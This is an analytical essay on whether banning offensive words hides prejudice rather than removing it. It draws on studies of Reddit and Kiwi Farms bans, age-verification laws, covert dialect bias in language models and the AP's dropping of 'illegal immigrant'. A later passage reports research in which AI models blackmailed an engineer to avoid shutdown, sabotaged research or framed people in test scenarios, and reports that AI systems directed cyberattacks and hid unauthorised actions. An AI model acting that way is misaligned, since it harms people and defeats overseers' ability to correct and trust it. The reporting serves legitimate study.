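Far-right users on TikTok also spread their messages through songs and other audio clips. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) tracked such videos and found that very few disappeared, even when the hatred was explicit in the sound or the text. The researchers suspect that TikTok relied heavily on viewers to report videos, and the viewers who saw these were unlikely to report them. If explicit text survived, these users had little need to hide their message in a song. Their use of sound is therefore weak evidence that filters push hatred into other forms, and better evidence that TikTok wasn't removing much of it.

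### Closing a forum on Reddit

The best measurements of displacement come from bans on whole forums rather than on particular words. Closing a forum removes its polite posts as well as its rude ones, and the members lose their meeting place. These cases can show how readily people move when an outlet closes, but a word filter leaves the meeting place open and may have quite different effects.

In 2015 Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums, closed several of them for harassment. They included r/fatpeoplehate, which had more than 150,000 subscribers and existed to ridicule photographs of fat people, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum with more than 20,000 subscribers. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) followed everyone who had posted in either forum at least five times that year. They matched each person by account age, number of posts and ratings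 from other users with someone who posted in related forums that Reddit had not closed.

More of the banned forums' members left Reddit than their matches did:

| | r/fatpeoplehate members | Matched users | r/CoonTown members | Matched users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 22,211 | 22,211 | 3,347 | 3,347 |
| Stopped posting | 21.2% | 10.5% | 19.3% | 15.7% |
| Deleted the account | 12.0% | 11.2% | 21.3% | 13.4% |

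Most members stayed, and posted about as much as one would expect from their matches. To see whether they had taken their hatred elsewhere on Reddit, the researchers had to search more than 100 million posts for it. They used software to find the 100 words that most distinguished each banned forum from the rest of the site. Then they read examples of each word and kept only those that people mostly used hatefully, 18 from r/fatpeoplehate and 23 from r/CoonTown.

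After the ban, r/fatpeoplehate members who stayed on Reddit used 91% fewer of these words relative to matched users, and r/CoonTown members used 81% fewer. With the full lists of 100 words, the reductions were 82% and 59%. The researchers also looked at the forums where former members at least doubled their activity (1,201 for r/fatpeoplehate and 275 for r/CoonTown). They found no significant increase in hateful words due to the ban among either the arrivals or the existing users of these forums.

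Reddit made it hard for the groups to meet again. Members quickly created replacement forums, but Reddit closed some before they could grow, and the rest died out within weeks. The researchers also heard that moderators of other forums were being careful, for fear that Reddit would close theirs next.

A list of 18 or 23 words has the same failings as any other blocklist. It included in-jokes and insults specific to the two forums, which people had less reason to use once the other members had gone. A former member who began expressing the same contempt in ordinary language would have looked reformed. The 80% to 90% falls are good evidence that the forums' vocabulary didn't spread across Reddit, but weaker evidence about hatred expressed in other words.

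Some members moved to Voat, a much smaller site with looser rules, where people set up replacements for both forums. The researchers found 1,536 people from r/fatpeoplehate with exactly the same username there, about 7% of the regular posters in their study. Others may have moved under different names. Chandrasekharan and colleagues conclude that Reddit had made these people "someone else's problem" and that the internet as a whole was probably no safer or less hateful.

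The study's figures don't support quite so gloomy a conclusion, because they don't show how much the migrants posted on Voat or who read it. By the sum above, the ban made the whole internet worse only if the extra hatred on Voat did more harm than the hatred that disappeared from Reddit. A fat person browsing Reddit was much less likely to see abuse posted on Voat than abuse posted on Reddit. On the other hand, the migrants may have become more extreme in each other's company, and the study has no data on this.

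### The failure to remove Kiwi Farms

Reddit could close a forum because it owned the site. Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organise harassment, had its own website, which its owner could restore in full from backups. Its members have published the private details of feminists, transgender people and people with disabilities, and some of their targets have killed themselves.

In August 2022 a member of the forum Kiwi Farms falsely told Canadian police that a transgender activist had committed murders, and armed officers went to her home. She started a campaign to make technology companies stop serving the forum. On 3 September Cloudflare stopped protecting it from attacks meant to overload it. A Russian competitor took over and dropped the forum two days later. Other companies also stopped serving it, including some that run the internet's main routes, and the forum disappeared completely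 for about a week in September and another in October.

*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) compares the forum's activity before and after the campaign, using posts the researchers had been collecting for years. Each time one web address failed, visitors moved to another. Many members also moved to the messaging service Telegram, and on some days the forum and its Telegram channels together carried more messages than the forum alone had before the campaign. When the forum returned, its members came back and the Telegram channels became quieter. The paper found no significant shift to the forum's main rival.

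By the end of 2022 Kiwi Farms was back online, but with only about half its former users, posts and visits. Most of the users it lost were casual members. The most active 9% of users had written about 80% of the posts, and half of that group stayed, while 87% of the other users left.

The publicity also attracted people. Searches for the forum rose sevenfold after Cloudflare withdrew, and visits briefly doubled, an example of the "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. About 1,500 newcomers posted after the disruption. For the first two weeks their posts were 2 to 2.5 times as toxic as before, as scored by Google's Perspective, but they later fell to the same level as everyone else's.

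Vu and colleagues say that the campaign clearly failed if its aim was to remove the forum, though halving the forum's activity might count as a success if the aim was only to hurt it. But activity returned to its old level at some point after the study period, and in mid-2023 the forum moved mainly to the dark web, a part of the internet that requires special software. The campaigners had lost interest within weeks, while the owner kept finding new suppliers.

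The number of posts is also a poor measure of the harm Kiwi Farms does to its victims. A small group of determined members could harass someone as badly as a large one, and the researchers had no police reports or other data on harassment outside the forum. If core members do most of the harm, losing 87% of the casual members may have helped very little, though losing half of the core might have helped a good deal.

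Other bans have had similarly mixed results. After Reddit restricted and later closed r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, members who moved to their own website posted less, but their posts were more toxic, according to earlier research that Vu and colleagues cite. That may be partly because the most committed members are the most likely to follow a group to a new site. After Reddit banned r/incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of sex, two independent forums appeared and grew rapidly. Groups seem to lose more people when they have to move again. When Voat itself shut down, only about half of its followers of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, moved to the next site.

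### Searches for pornography

Research on American age-verification laws comes closest to measuring both what disappeared and what came back. In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring pornography websites to check that visitors are adults. By January 2026, 25 states had such laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in June 2025.

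Of the two largest sites, Pornhub checked ages in Louisiana and blocked visitors from nearly all the other states that passed laws, while XVideos, a Czech site, ignored the laws. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google search data to see where people went. They estimated what would have happened without the laws from a statistical model of searches in states that had none. They chose their main method in advance and then checked the results under hundreds of alternative choices.

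In the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for XVideos rose by 48%. Searches for VPNs, which can make a visitor appear to be in another state, rose by 24%.

The first two percentages look as if they almost cancel out, but Pornhub had started with about three times as many searches. If XVideos had 100 searches before the law and Pornhub had 300, then

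- Pornhub lost 51% of 300, or 153 searches
- XVideos gained 48% of 100, or 48 searches
- the two together lost 105 of their 400 searches, or about 26%.

So about a third of the lost searches reappeared at XVideos. In the terms used above, *n* is 153 and *m* is 48, so the law would have increased total harm only if each visit to XVideos did more than three times the harm of a visit to Pornhub. In the published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), Lang and colleagues conclude that the laws probably reduced overall consumption.

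The true displacement was probably greater than a third. The two sites have only about 40% of the market, and some people must have gone to other sites that ignored the law. Searches for "porn" rose by 4%, which fits this. Some people may also have kept visiting Pornhub through a VPN, and Google may have counted their searches in a different state. If just over 100 of the 153 missing searches ended in visits to sites that the researchers didn't track, there would be no net reduction.

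Still, neither this evidence nor the Reddit study nor the criminological reviews come close to showing that everything came back. Premise 3 is true if it means that some blocked material usually reappears. The stronger claim, that displacement cancels the benefit, has little support in studies that measured both, and hardly anyone has measured both for word filters.

The searches also can't show whether the laws protected children, because Google's data don't separate children from adults. Many of the people who abandoned Pornhub may have been adults who didn't want to show identification to a pornography site, while teenagers, who couldn't pass the check, had the strongest reason to look for a site without one.

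## What stays in a language model when its offensive words are gone

The fourth premise of the Potemkin-village objection is that a prejudice remains after a filter hides it. This is hard to test on people, because an interviewer often can't tell whether someone who has stopped using a slur has changed their mind or is only keeping quiet. Language models are easier to test, because researchers can put the same question to a model thousands of times with one detail changed. They can also sometimes compare versions from before and after a company trained the model not to make racist statements.

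Companies have at least four ways to make a model less offensive:

- An output filter checks what the model has written and blocks some of it. The model itself doesn't change.
- Feedback training adjusts the model so that it produces more of the answers that people rate highly. It comes after the model has learned language from a huge collection of text, and it is a common form of "alignment", which means training a model to behave as its developers intend.
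- Teaching reasons means training the model on explanations of why some conduct is better, as well as on examples of good conduct.
- Filtering the training data removes harmful documents before the model can learn from them.

Premise 4 needs no experiment in the case of an output filter, because the filter acts after the model has produced an answer and doesn't change whatever led to it. If a model steers a job applicant towards kitchen work because of a prejudice, a blocklist won't catch it, since "cook" isn't an offensive word. The best-known experiments concern feedback training, so they support the objection to word filters only by analogy.

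### Two earlier cases

Before chatbots, many language programs relied on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. Embeddings picked up stereotypes from the text they came from, and researchers devised ways to "debias" them. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two of these methods and found that they mostly hid the bias. After treatment, "nurse" might no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it could still be close to "receptionist" and other stereotypically female jobs. Gonen and Goldberg could still recover the gender information from the distances between supposedly neutral words. The methods did well by their inventors' definition of bias but much less well by other measures.

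Google's response to the "gorilla" labels in its photo app was cruder, since it just blocked the word. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) summarises tests that The New York Times ran eight years after the original mistake. In a collection that included primates, Google Photos still found no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's app had the same gap, and returned a result for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape.

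Outsiders can't tell from an empty search result whether the software would still confuse Black people with apes. The block completely prevents that particular insult, and few people need to search their photos for gorillas. But if the software still recognises dark-skinned people badly, the same weakness could affect other features, where there is no word to block.

### One message in two dialects

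Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, looked for racism in language models without mentioning race. They adapted a method that linguists have used since 1960, in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues gave the models written text instead, using 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy".

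The researchers inserted each version into an unfinished sentence, such as "a person who says … tends to be". They then read off the probability that the model gave to each possible next word, such as "intelligent" or "lazy". For *n* pairs of tweets, the score of a word *x* is

score(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ log [*P*(*x* after the African American English version) / *P*(*x* after the standard version)].

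If "lazy" had a probability of 2% after a tweet in African American English and 1% after its translation, that pair would raise the score for "lazy". A word equally likely after both versions would score zero. Because the two versions mean the same thing, only the dialect can explain a difference. The researchers also compared 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, since speakers of different dialects often discuss different topics, and got similar results.

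The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, that asked Americans to pick the five words that best described various ethnic groups. The following lists appear in the preprint.

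| Who judged whom | Top five adjectives |
|---|---|
| Americans on African Americans, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| Americans on African Americans, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4 on African Americans, by name | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4 on writers of African American English | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

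The last two rows are the strongest evidence yet for the facade claim. GPT-4 described the group more favorably than any sample of Americans ever had when the prompt named it, but used only negative adjectives when the prompt contained only the dialect. Critics who raise this objection call this covert bias, meaning unequal treatment that persists without any hostile words about the group.

Hofmann and colleagues also say that the models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any human stereotypes recorded in experiments. This is less convincing, because the people were judging a named group, while the models were judging the author of a tweet. People who read the same tweets might have been just as harsh. In an experiment the researchers cite, listeners found a Black speaker giving an alibi more criminal and less trustworthy when the speaker used African American English.

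The researchers tested whether the models were biased against all nonstandard English by trying Appalachian English and texts with random errors. Neither adequately explained the results. They also tested eight features of African American English separately, including "finna" for something about to happen and "ain't" as a general negative. Each feature triggered the stereotypes by itself, and texts with more of these features triggered stronger stereotypes.

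### Jobs, verdicts and sentences

Associations with adjectives might have no practical effect, so the researchers next asked the models to make decisions. In the first test, the models matched the people who wrote the tweets with 84 occupations. The models were less likely to link users of African American English with any job. The jobs they linked least with the dialect, such as professor, psychologist and economist, mostly required a degree. Those they linked most with it included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. Across occupations, the strength of the link with the dialect accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige.

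The other two tests were imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. In the first, the charge was an unspecified crime, and the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In the second, the models were told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder and had to choose between life imprisonment and death. They chose death for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

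The percentages show that the bias affects the model's choices, which are expressed in words like "convicted" that no filter would block. They can't be used to estimate injustice in real trials, because no court decides a case by reading one of the defendant's tweets. Hofmann and colleagues don't recommend using AI for such decisions.

The hiring test is closer to real life. Companies already use software to screen applicants, sometimes by analysing their social media posts. If such a system marked an applicant down for dialect, the applicant would have no offensive remark to complain about.

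### What feedback training changed

Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of feedback training by comparing GPT-3, which had none, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. Asked explicitly about African Americans, GPT-3 produced "aggressive", "loud", "radical", "musical" and "lazy". GPT-3.5 produced "brilliant", "passionate", "musical", "imaginative" and "artistic". GPT-3.5's adjectives averaged about 1.05 on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

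The covert adjectives hardly improved. GPT-3's were "dirty", "ignorant", "stupid", "loud" and "lazy", and GPT-3.5's were "lazy", "aggressive", "dirty", "rude" and "suspicious". The adjectives' average rating went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The strength of the covert stereotypes rose from 0.153 to 0.187, which could also be due to chance.

Feedback training widened the gap between overt and covert stereotypes because the overt answers improved. The paper's abstract says that training "exacerbates" this discrepancy, which is easy to misread as saying that training made the covert racism worse. Covert bias did increase with model size. Larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones and showed less prejudice when the prompt named African Americans, but they showed more prejudice against the dialect.

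The comparison also covers only two products, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and OpenAI may have changed more between them than the feedback. With nine prompts for each, the comparison could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

Hofmann and colleagues have a simple explanation for the result. Developers know about open racism and try to remove it through feedback training and by filtering training data, as Google's researchers did with the blocklist for C4. Fewer people know about prejudice against dialects, and the usual collections of feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects equally. Meanwhile, the web contains plenty of material that could teach it the opposite, including parodies of Black speech. If this is right, the covert bias remained because nobody had designed the feedback training to remove it.

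### Sorting words

A second group of experiments adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. Many people who sincerely support equality are faster when "bad" words share a category with a minority. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, gave eight feedback-trained models a list of words and asked them to write one of two labels, such as "black" or "white", after each. The score is

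bias = (share of label A's words that fit the stereotype of A) + (share of label B's words that fit the stereotype of B) − 1.

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no bias. In one example, GPT-4 labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black", which gives 8/8 + 8/8 − 1 = 1. If it had labelled only six words in each group that way, the score would have been 0.5.

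The same GPT-4 did very well on ordinary bias tests. In one, it answered "not enough info" to 98% of questions that invited a guess based on a stereotype. On the sorting task, the eight models showed significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes, most strongly for race. The research appeared in *PNAS* in 2025, but the models date from 2023 and early 2024.

A high score on this test is weaker evidence of prejudice than it looks. The model gets eight pleasant words, eight unpleasant ones and two labels, and the obvious way to sort them is to put the pleasant words under one label and the unpleasant words under the other. A model that knows the stereotype can use it to choose which label gets the pleasant words, without being disposed to treat anyone badly. Psychologists have argued for years about what the test measures, even in people.

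Bai and colleagues therefore also asked the models to make decisions. For example, a model might write short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommend one as an executive and the other as a secretary. GPT-4 more often recommended candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for the lower-status job. Across the eight models, decisions were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but less strongly than the word sorting. The models refused about a fifth of the decision tasks.

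*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison than the one between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because it compares two versions of the same model, Llama 3, an open model from 2024. The base version has only learned to continue text, and the other version has been aligned. The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts. In some, they asked the model explicitly how far it agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In others, they asked it to pair the words itself. The table gives the share of answers that linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons, for the largest model they tested.

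| Type of prompt | Unbiased answer | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: asks for agreement | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit: asks for pairings | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Here alignment made the implicit result worse. Sun and colleagues think this is because the aligned model no longer treats "black" as a possible reference to race. When they replaced the colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's implicit score fell to 38.5%, so it linked the Black names with bad things less often than chance. When they kept the colour words and made clear that they meant colours, the score was 93.6%, almost the same as with no explanation.

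The researchers then examined a smaller version of the model. A model represents each word as a set of internal numbers that change as it processes the prompt. They copied the numbers for "black" and "white" from the pairing task into a new question, which asked whether a word referred to race or colour. The aligned model leaned towards colour, while the base model was about evenly split. They then replaced the numbers in the pairing task with ones taken from the phrase "Race: black and white". This cut the smaller model's bias from 97.3% to 71.2%, and worked best in the early stages of processing. They propose that the model's safeguards activate only if it first identifies the subject as race.

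The results also fit a less worrying explanation. If the aligned model treats "black" as a colour, it may pair it with "revolver" because many revolvers are black, and with gloomy words because English speakers often do. Making it treat the word as a race would then lower the score, because the question would no longer be about colours. Either way, an employer's software is more likely to process the name DeShawn than the bare word "black", and with names the aligned model did better than chance.

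### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models still show covert bias against dialects. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested how ten models from several parts of the world would describe a possible neighbour, roommate or tenant. Nine linked African American English more strongly with negative adjectives when the writer was a neighbour, and all ten did when the writer was a roommate. Buying a model from outside the United States would so not avoid this prejudice, even though its roots are American.

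*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found similar prejudice against people who write in German dialects. On a scale where zero means no bias, GPT-5 Mini's association between dialect and "uneducated" scored 1.0 when it chose adjectives and 0.91 when it made decisions about people. Larger models were again more biased than smaller ones from the same family. The models also considered dialect speakers friendlier, as many Germans do, so they seem to have learned the whole stereotype, including the positive part.

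*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) measured how strongly language models link Straattaal, a Dutch street dialect with roots in several immigrant communities, with names typical of people with a migration background. The newest models tested scored highest, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.87 and GPT-5.1 at 0.80, while the smaller Gemma 3 scored 0.48. Part of that link is accurate knowledge of who uses the dialect, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is prejudiced against its speakers.

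In the German and Dutch results, naming the dialect made the bias stronger, whereas in Hofmann's, naming African Americans made GPT-4 complimentary. But *Aligning to What?* (2025) applied Hofmann's method to other feedback-trained models, and all of them gave African Americans negative adjectives when the prompt named the group. Feedback training seems to produce polite answers only where developers have worked at it, and they have worked hardest on the best-known American prejudices.

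*ImplicitBBQ* (2026), however, found almost no bias in the three commercial models it tested. They nearly always answered correctly, whether the text named a person's social group or only hinted at it through the person's characteristics. One of them was GPT-5 Mini, which did so badly on German dialects. Models that anyone can download did worse. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 had the highest bias score on the questions that only hinted at the group, 0.39.

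The form of the questions probably explains part of this contrast. *ImplicitBBQ* includes questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer, and a model does well by saying so. The dialect tests measure which adjective or person a model leans towards, so declining to answer helps less. In practice, a chatbot can usually decline to guess whether a stranger is lazy, but a program that ranks job applicants has to place some below others.

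Letting a model reason before it answers may also help. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it reduces implicit bias, but only selectively. Most leading models now do this, so results from models that answered immediately may overstate the problem. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also about a year old when the Dutch study appeared, and their successors may behave better or worse.

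### Training on the test

If covert bias survives because no training targeted it, developers could train against it. Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026) did this in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, training models to judge a tweet the same way in either dialect. The training reduced the average bias for some traits when the models judged one tweet at a time, but the improvement didn't hold consistently when they judged both versions together. An employer using a model to choose between two candidates would be in the second situation.

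Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had a similar experience with a very different kind of misconduct. In fictional scenarios, some of its older models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to prevent this. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three scenarios that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

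| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 cases like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar cases, in which the AI also reasons about its values | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that training | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user on an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

Training on the examples in the second row achieved little, even though every one showed the right behaviour. Adding the reasons for that behaviour made most of the difference. The advice in the last row used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like cases and worked as well, although it looked very different from the test. In the advice conversations, a user faces the dilemma and only wants an opinion, whereas in the test the AI itself has the chance to do wrong. The quality of the advice also mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten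 each piece to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues then ran a broader set of audits unlike any of the training. Training on test-like cases had improved test results but had not reduced misconduct in these audits, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on test-like cases and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with the broader training. The researchers consider narrow training risky because it leaves most of the problem in place and spoils a test that could have revealed it.

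This is the closest thing in AI research to a Potemkin village. The same study found a better approach in another experiment, where training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the gains from the documents lasted through later training by trial and error.

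A blackmail rate of 19% is still high, and the results come from one company's tests of its own models. Kutasov and colleagues didn't measure racial bias. Their results make it plausible that teaching a model why dialect is a bad guide to character would work better than training it on pairs of tweets, but nobody has compared the two.

Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Studying what happens inside models, as Lindsey's team does, has become more urgent partly because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Inspecting only what a model writes will therefore miss more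 than it used to, including prejudices and plans to cheat.

### Removing the data instead

Filtering the training data looks like the most thorough remedy, because a model can't repeat what it never learned. Two studies from 2025 reached apparently opposite conclusions about it. One of them, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), studied dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, and found that filtering builds safeguards that are hard to remove. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because a user can retrain them and remove the more polite behavior added at the end of training.

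*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) studied toxic language instead, using models trained on varying amounts of it. Models trained on more of it produced more toxic text at first, but they were better at recognising toxicity and represented it internally in a way that was easier to separate from everything else, so later training could remove it more easily. Too much toxic data, however, seemed to make a model harder to correct.

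Both results can be right. A model can safely lack the recipe for a weapon, but it has to recognise an insult to avoid writing one or to help someone who has received one. Sun and colleagues' experiment fits this too, because making Llama 3 more aware of race reduced its bias.

Neither study measured covert bias, and filtering training data for offensive words would work poorly against it. Such a filter removes pages that contain slurs but keeps polite pages that treat Black speech as a sign of stupidity. If the blocklist also deletes a large share of what African Americans write, as the one for C4 did, the model is trained on fewer ordinary examples that might have weakened that association.

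## Whether banning words changes attitudes

A language model can remain biased after it stops producing offensive words. Finding out whether the same is true of people requires looking at taboo lists, such as newsroom style rules. Several well-known critics believe such lists change how people talk but not what they think.

### Three sceptics

In a video for Big Think, the philosopher Slavoj Žižek complains that political correctness is a form of self-discipline that doesn't let anyone overcome racism, and he calls the result "oppressed controlled racism". He compares it to a boss who acts like a friend. Staff can easily rebel against a boss who shouts, but protesting to a friendly one seems rude, so good manners hide and protect the boss's power. Žižek would prefer people to trade dirty jokes about themselves, as he remembers Serbs, Croats and Bosnians doing when he was young.

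He grants that political correctness is better than open racism, and that telling such jokes well is "a great art". His evidence is mostly stories about people who laughed and became his friends, which leaves out anyone who was hurt and walked away. He also says the Yugoslav jokes disappeared as ethnic tension grew before the wars of the 1990s. This suggests that hostility ended the jokes, so it isn't evidence that more jokes would have prevented the hostility. A writer for Open Culture found it debatable whether his examples apply to the United States.

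George Packer's *The Moral Case Against Equity Language* (2023) criticises the language guides that many American organisations give their staff. The one from the Sierra Club, an environmental group, discourages "stand", "Americans", "blind" and "crazy". Packer thinks the guides' writers want a world without injustice, can't bring it about, and so turn to something they can control. He argues that prison is just as brutal if people call a prisoner "a person experiencing the criminal-justice system", and that poor people know they are poor. The historian Prior notes in *Can Diction Make People Sensitive?* that the print edition's subtitle was "Banning words won't make the world more just". Packer doesn't object to avoiding slurs or to calling people what they ask to be called.

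A third complaint is what the psychologist Steven Pinker called the "euphemism treadmill". A polite word replaces a stigmatised one, but people still think badly of whatever it refers to, so the new word picks up the old stigma and needs replacing too. Packer describes the same process. The American Cancer Society, for example, prefers "marginalized" to "underserved", but the National Recreation and Park Association warns that "marginalized" now has negative connotations.

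All three arguments depend on the assumption that words reflect attitudes but don't shape them. If people's opinion of a group determines how its name sounds, a new name can't improve that opinion.

Packer isn't consistent about this. He also complains that a new term "wins an argument without having to debate", and gives the example of "justice-involved person", which San Francisco's Board of Supervisors uses instead of "felon". That complaint makes sense only if words influence what people think. New words could also be useful despite the treadmill. If a new word takes 20 years to acquire a stigma, it could bring people 20 years of better treatment, provided that words affect how people treat each other.

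In *George Packer is kind of right about equity language guides*, Karpf (2023), a former Sierra Club board member who teaches political communication, dismisses alarm about "cancel culture" but agrees with Packer that the guides make advocates worse at their job. He argues that advice not to alienate allies is sensible for one person, but in an organisation with hundreds of staff it produces writing that aims to avoid offence instead of persuading the public. Karpf would have environmentalists describe their values as American because it is effective. He therefore believes that wording affects opinion, but that the guides often recommend the wrong words.

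### The Associated Press drops a phrase

In April 2013 the Associated Press (AP), which supplies news reports to newspapers and broadcasters across the United States, banned the phrase "illegal immigrant" from its copy. It had recommended the phrase until then. In *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, the economist Djourelova (2023) used the ban as a natural experiment, an event that happens to change one thing for some people much more than for others.

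Some newspapers copy far more AP text than others do. If the phrase affects readers, their opinions should have changed most where local papers had relied most on the AP:

effect = change where papers relied heavily on the AP − change where they relied on it little.

Subtracting the second change removes the influence of national events, such as a presidential speech about immigration, as long as they affected both kinds of place equally.

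To measure newspapers' reliance on the AP before the ban, Djourelova had to identify which of their articles came from it. Credits were unreliable, because even papers that copied an opening paragraph almost word for word named the AP at most 60% of the time. According to the study's *Online Appendix* (2023), she therefore also used software to compare articles with the previous day's AP reports, and counted an article as copied if more than half of its text matched.

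The phrase virtually disappeared from the AP's reports. Across about 2,400 news outlets, it appeared in an average of 25% of articles mentioning immigrants before the ban and 14% afterwards. The ban didn't cause all of this decline, since use of the phrase also fell in outlets that took little from the AP. But the share fell by 7.2 percentage points more in outlets with above-median reliance on the AP than in the rest. In an earlier version of the study, *Media persuasion through slanted language* (2020), Djourelova put the relative decline at 28%.

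The American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023) reports no change after the ban in how often the AP wrote about immigration or how positive its tone was. Apart from the banned phrase, the AP's language also moved no closer to that of either party in Congress.

### Who changed their minds

Djourelova then used a political survey of about 192,000 people in 2,143 counties. After the ban, support for increasing border security was 0.8 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of reliance on the AP. Overall support was about 55%, and the 0.8-point difference is about 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats.

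Support also fell for letting police question people they suspect of being in the country illegally, for fining businesses that employ such people and for denying them public services. Views on granting legal status to long-standing workers showed no clear change in any year. The border question was usually about the number of patrols and didn't contain the banned phrase, so people weren't just reacting differently to its wording.

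Attitudes changed mostly among moderates and people in places with few immigrants. In the 2020 version, the effect came from frequent readers. We would expect this pattern if newspapers caused the change, because moderates are less committed to a position and people who know few immigrants depend more on the news.

Two other checks support the result. Reuters, another large news agency, didn't change its wording until 2014, and then did so less abruptly. Reliance on Reuters didn't predict a similar shift in opinion. The AP ban also had no detectable effect on opinion about nine other subjects, including abortion, gay marriage, healthcare and taxes, so AP-reliant places weren't simply becoming more liberal.

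The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. Djourelova estimates that each percentage-point fall in the phrase's share of local immigration articles reduced support for border security by about 0.45 points. Taken literally, this implies that a newspaper that switched from always using the phrase to never using it would lower support by 45 points. The estimate is imprecise and shouldn't be extrapolated that far, but even for small changes in usage, the effect seems large for a single phrase.

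A simpler analysis also found no relationship between how often local papers used the phrase and how harsh their readers' views were, once Djourelova allowed for differences between people, counties and years. Papers may choose their words to suit their readers or the day's events, which is a good reason to rely on the comparison based on the ban instead. But the evidence that the phrase itself matters still depends heavily on that one comparison.

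Firsin (2026), in *Social networks and spread of immigration attitudes*, found that people became less hostile to immigration if they lived in areas with more Facebook ties to the counties where the ban had the most effect. The change was larger among people who used social media for political information. Firsin thinks the most likely explanation is that attitudes changed in the connected counties and then spread through these ties. If so, the ban also affected the places that Djourelova used for comparison, and the 0.8 points may be an underestimate.

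### A kinder name or less information

The ban may have changed opinion because stories left out information, not because the wording was kinder. The AP mostly stopped mentioning legal status directly instead of replacing the label. In the outlets that copied its reports, approved substitutes such as "living in the country illegally" increased by only about a fifth as much as the banned phrase declined. Readers therefore learned less about the people in a story and may have imagined a different group of immigrants.

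Survey experiments can separate the effect of changing a label from the effect of losing information. Researchers ask randomly chosen groups the same questions with different labels. Djourelova converted the results of several such experiments to a common measure, the percentage change in negative views of immigrants or in support for restrictive policies.

| Wording | Change |
|---|---|
| "Undocumented workers" instead of "illegal aliens" | −10.6% |
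| "Undocumented immigrants" instead of "illegal immigrants" | −8.1% and −9.1% in two studies, no effect in two others |
| "Immigrants" instead of "illegal immigrants" | −29.1% |
| "Latino immigrants" instead of "undocumented Latino immigrants" | −6.3% |
| "Opportunity to become citizen" instead of "amnesty" | −17.8% |

Changing the label had a modest effect or none. The largest effect, reported in *The immigrant labeling effect* (Rucker, Murphy and Quintanilla), came from leaving out legal status altogether. But leaving it out had the smallest measurable effect in the study of Latino immigrants, so information about legal status doesn't explain everything.

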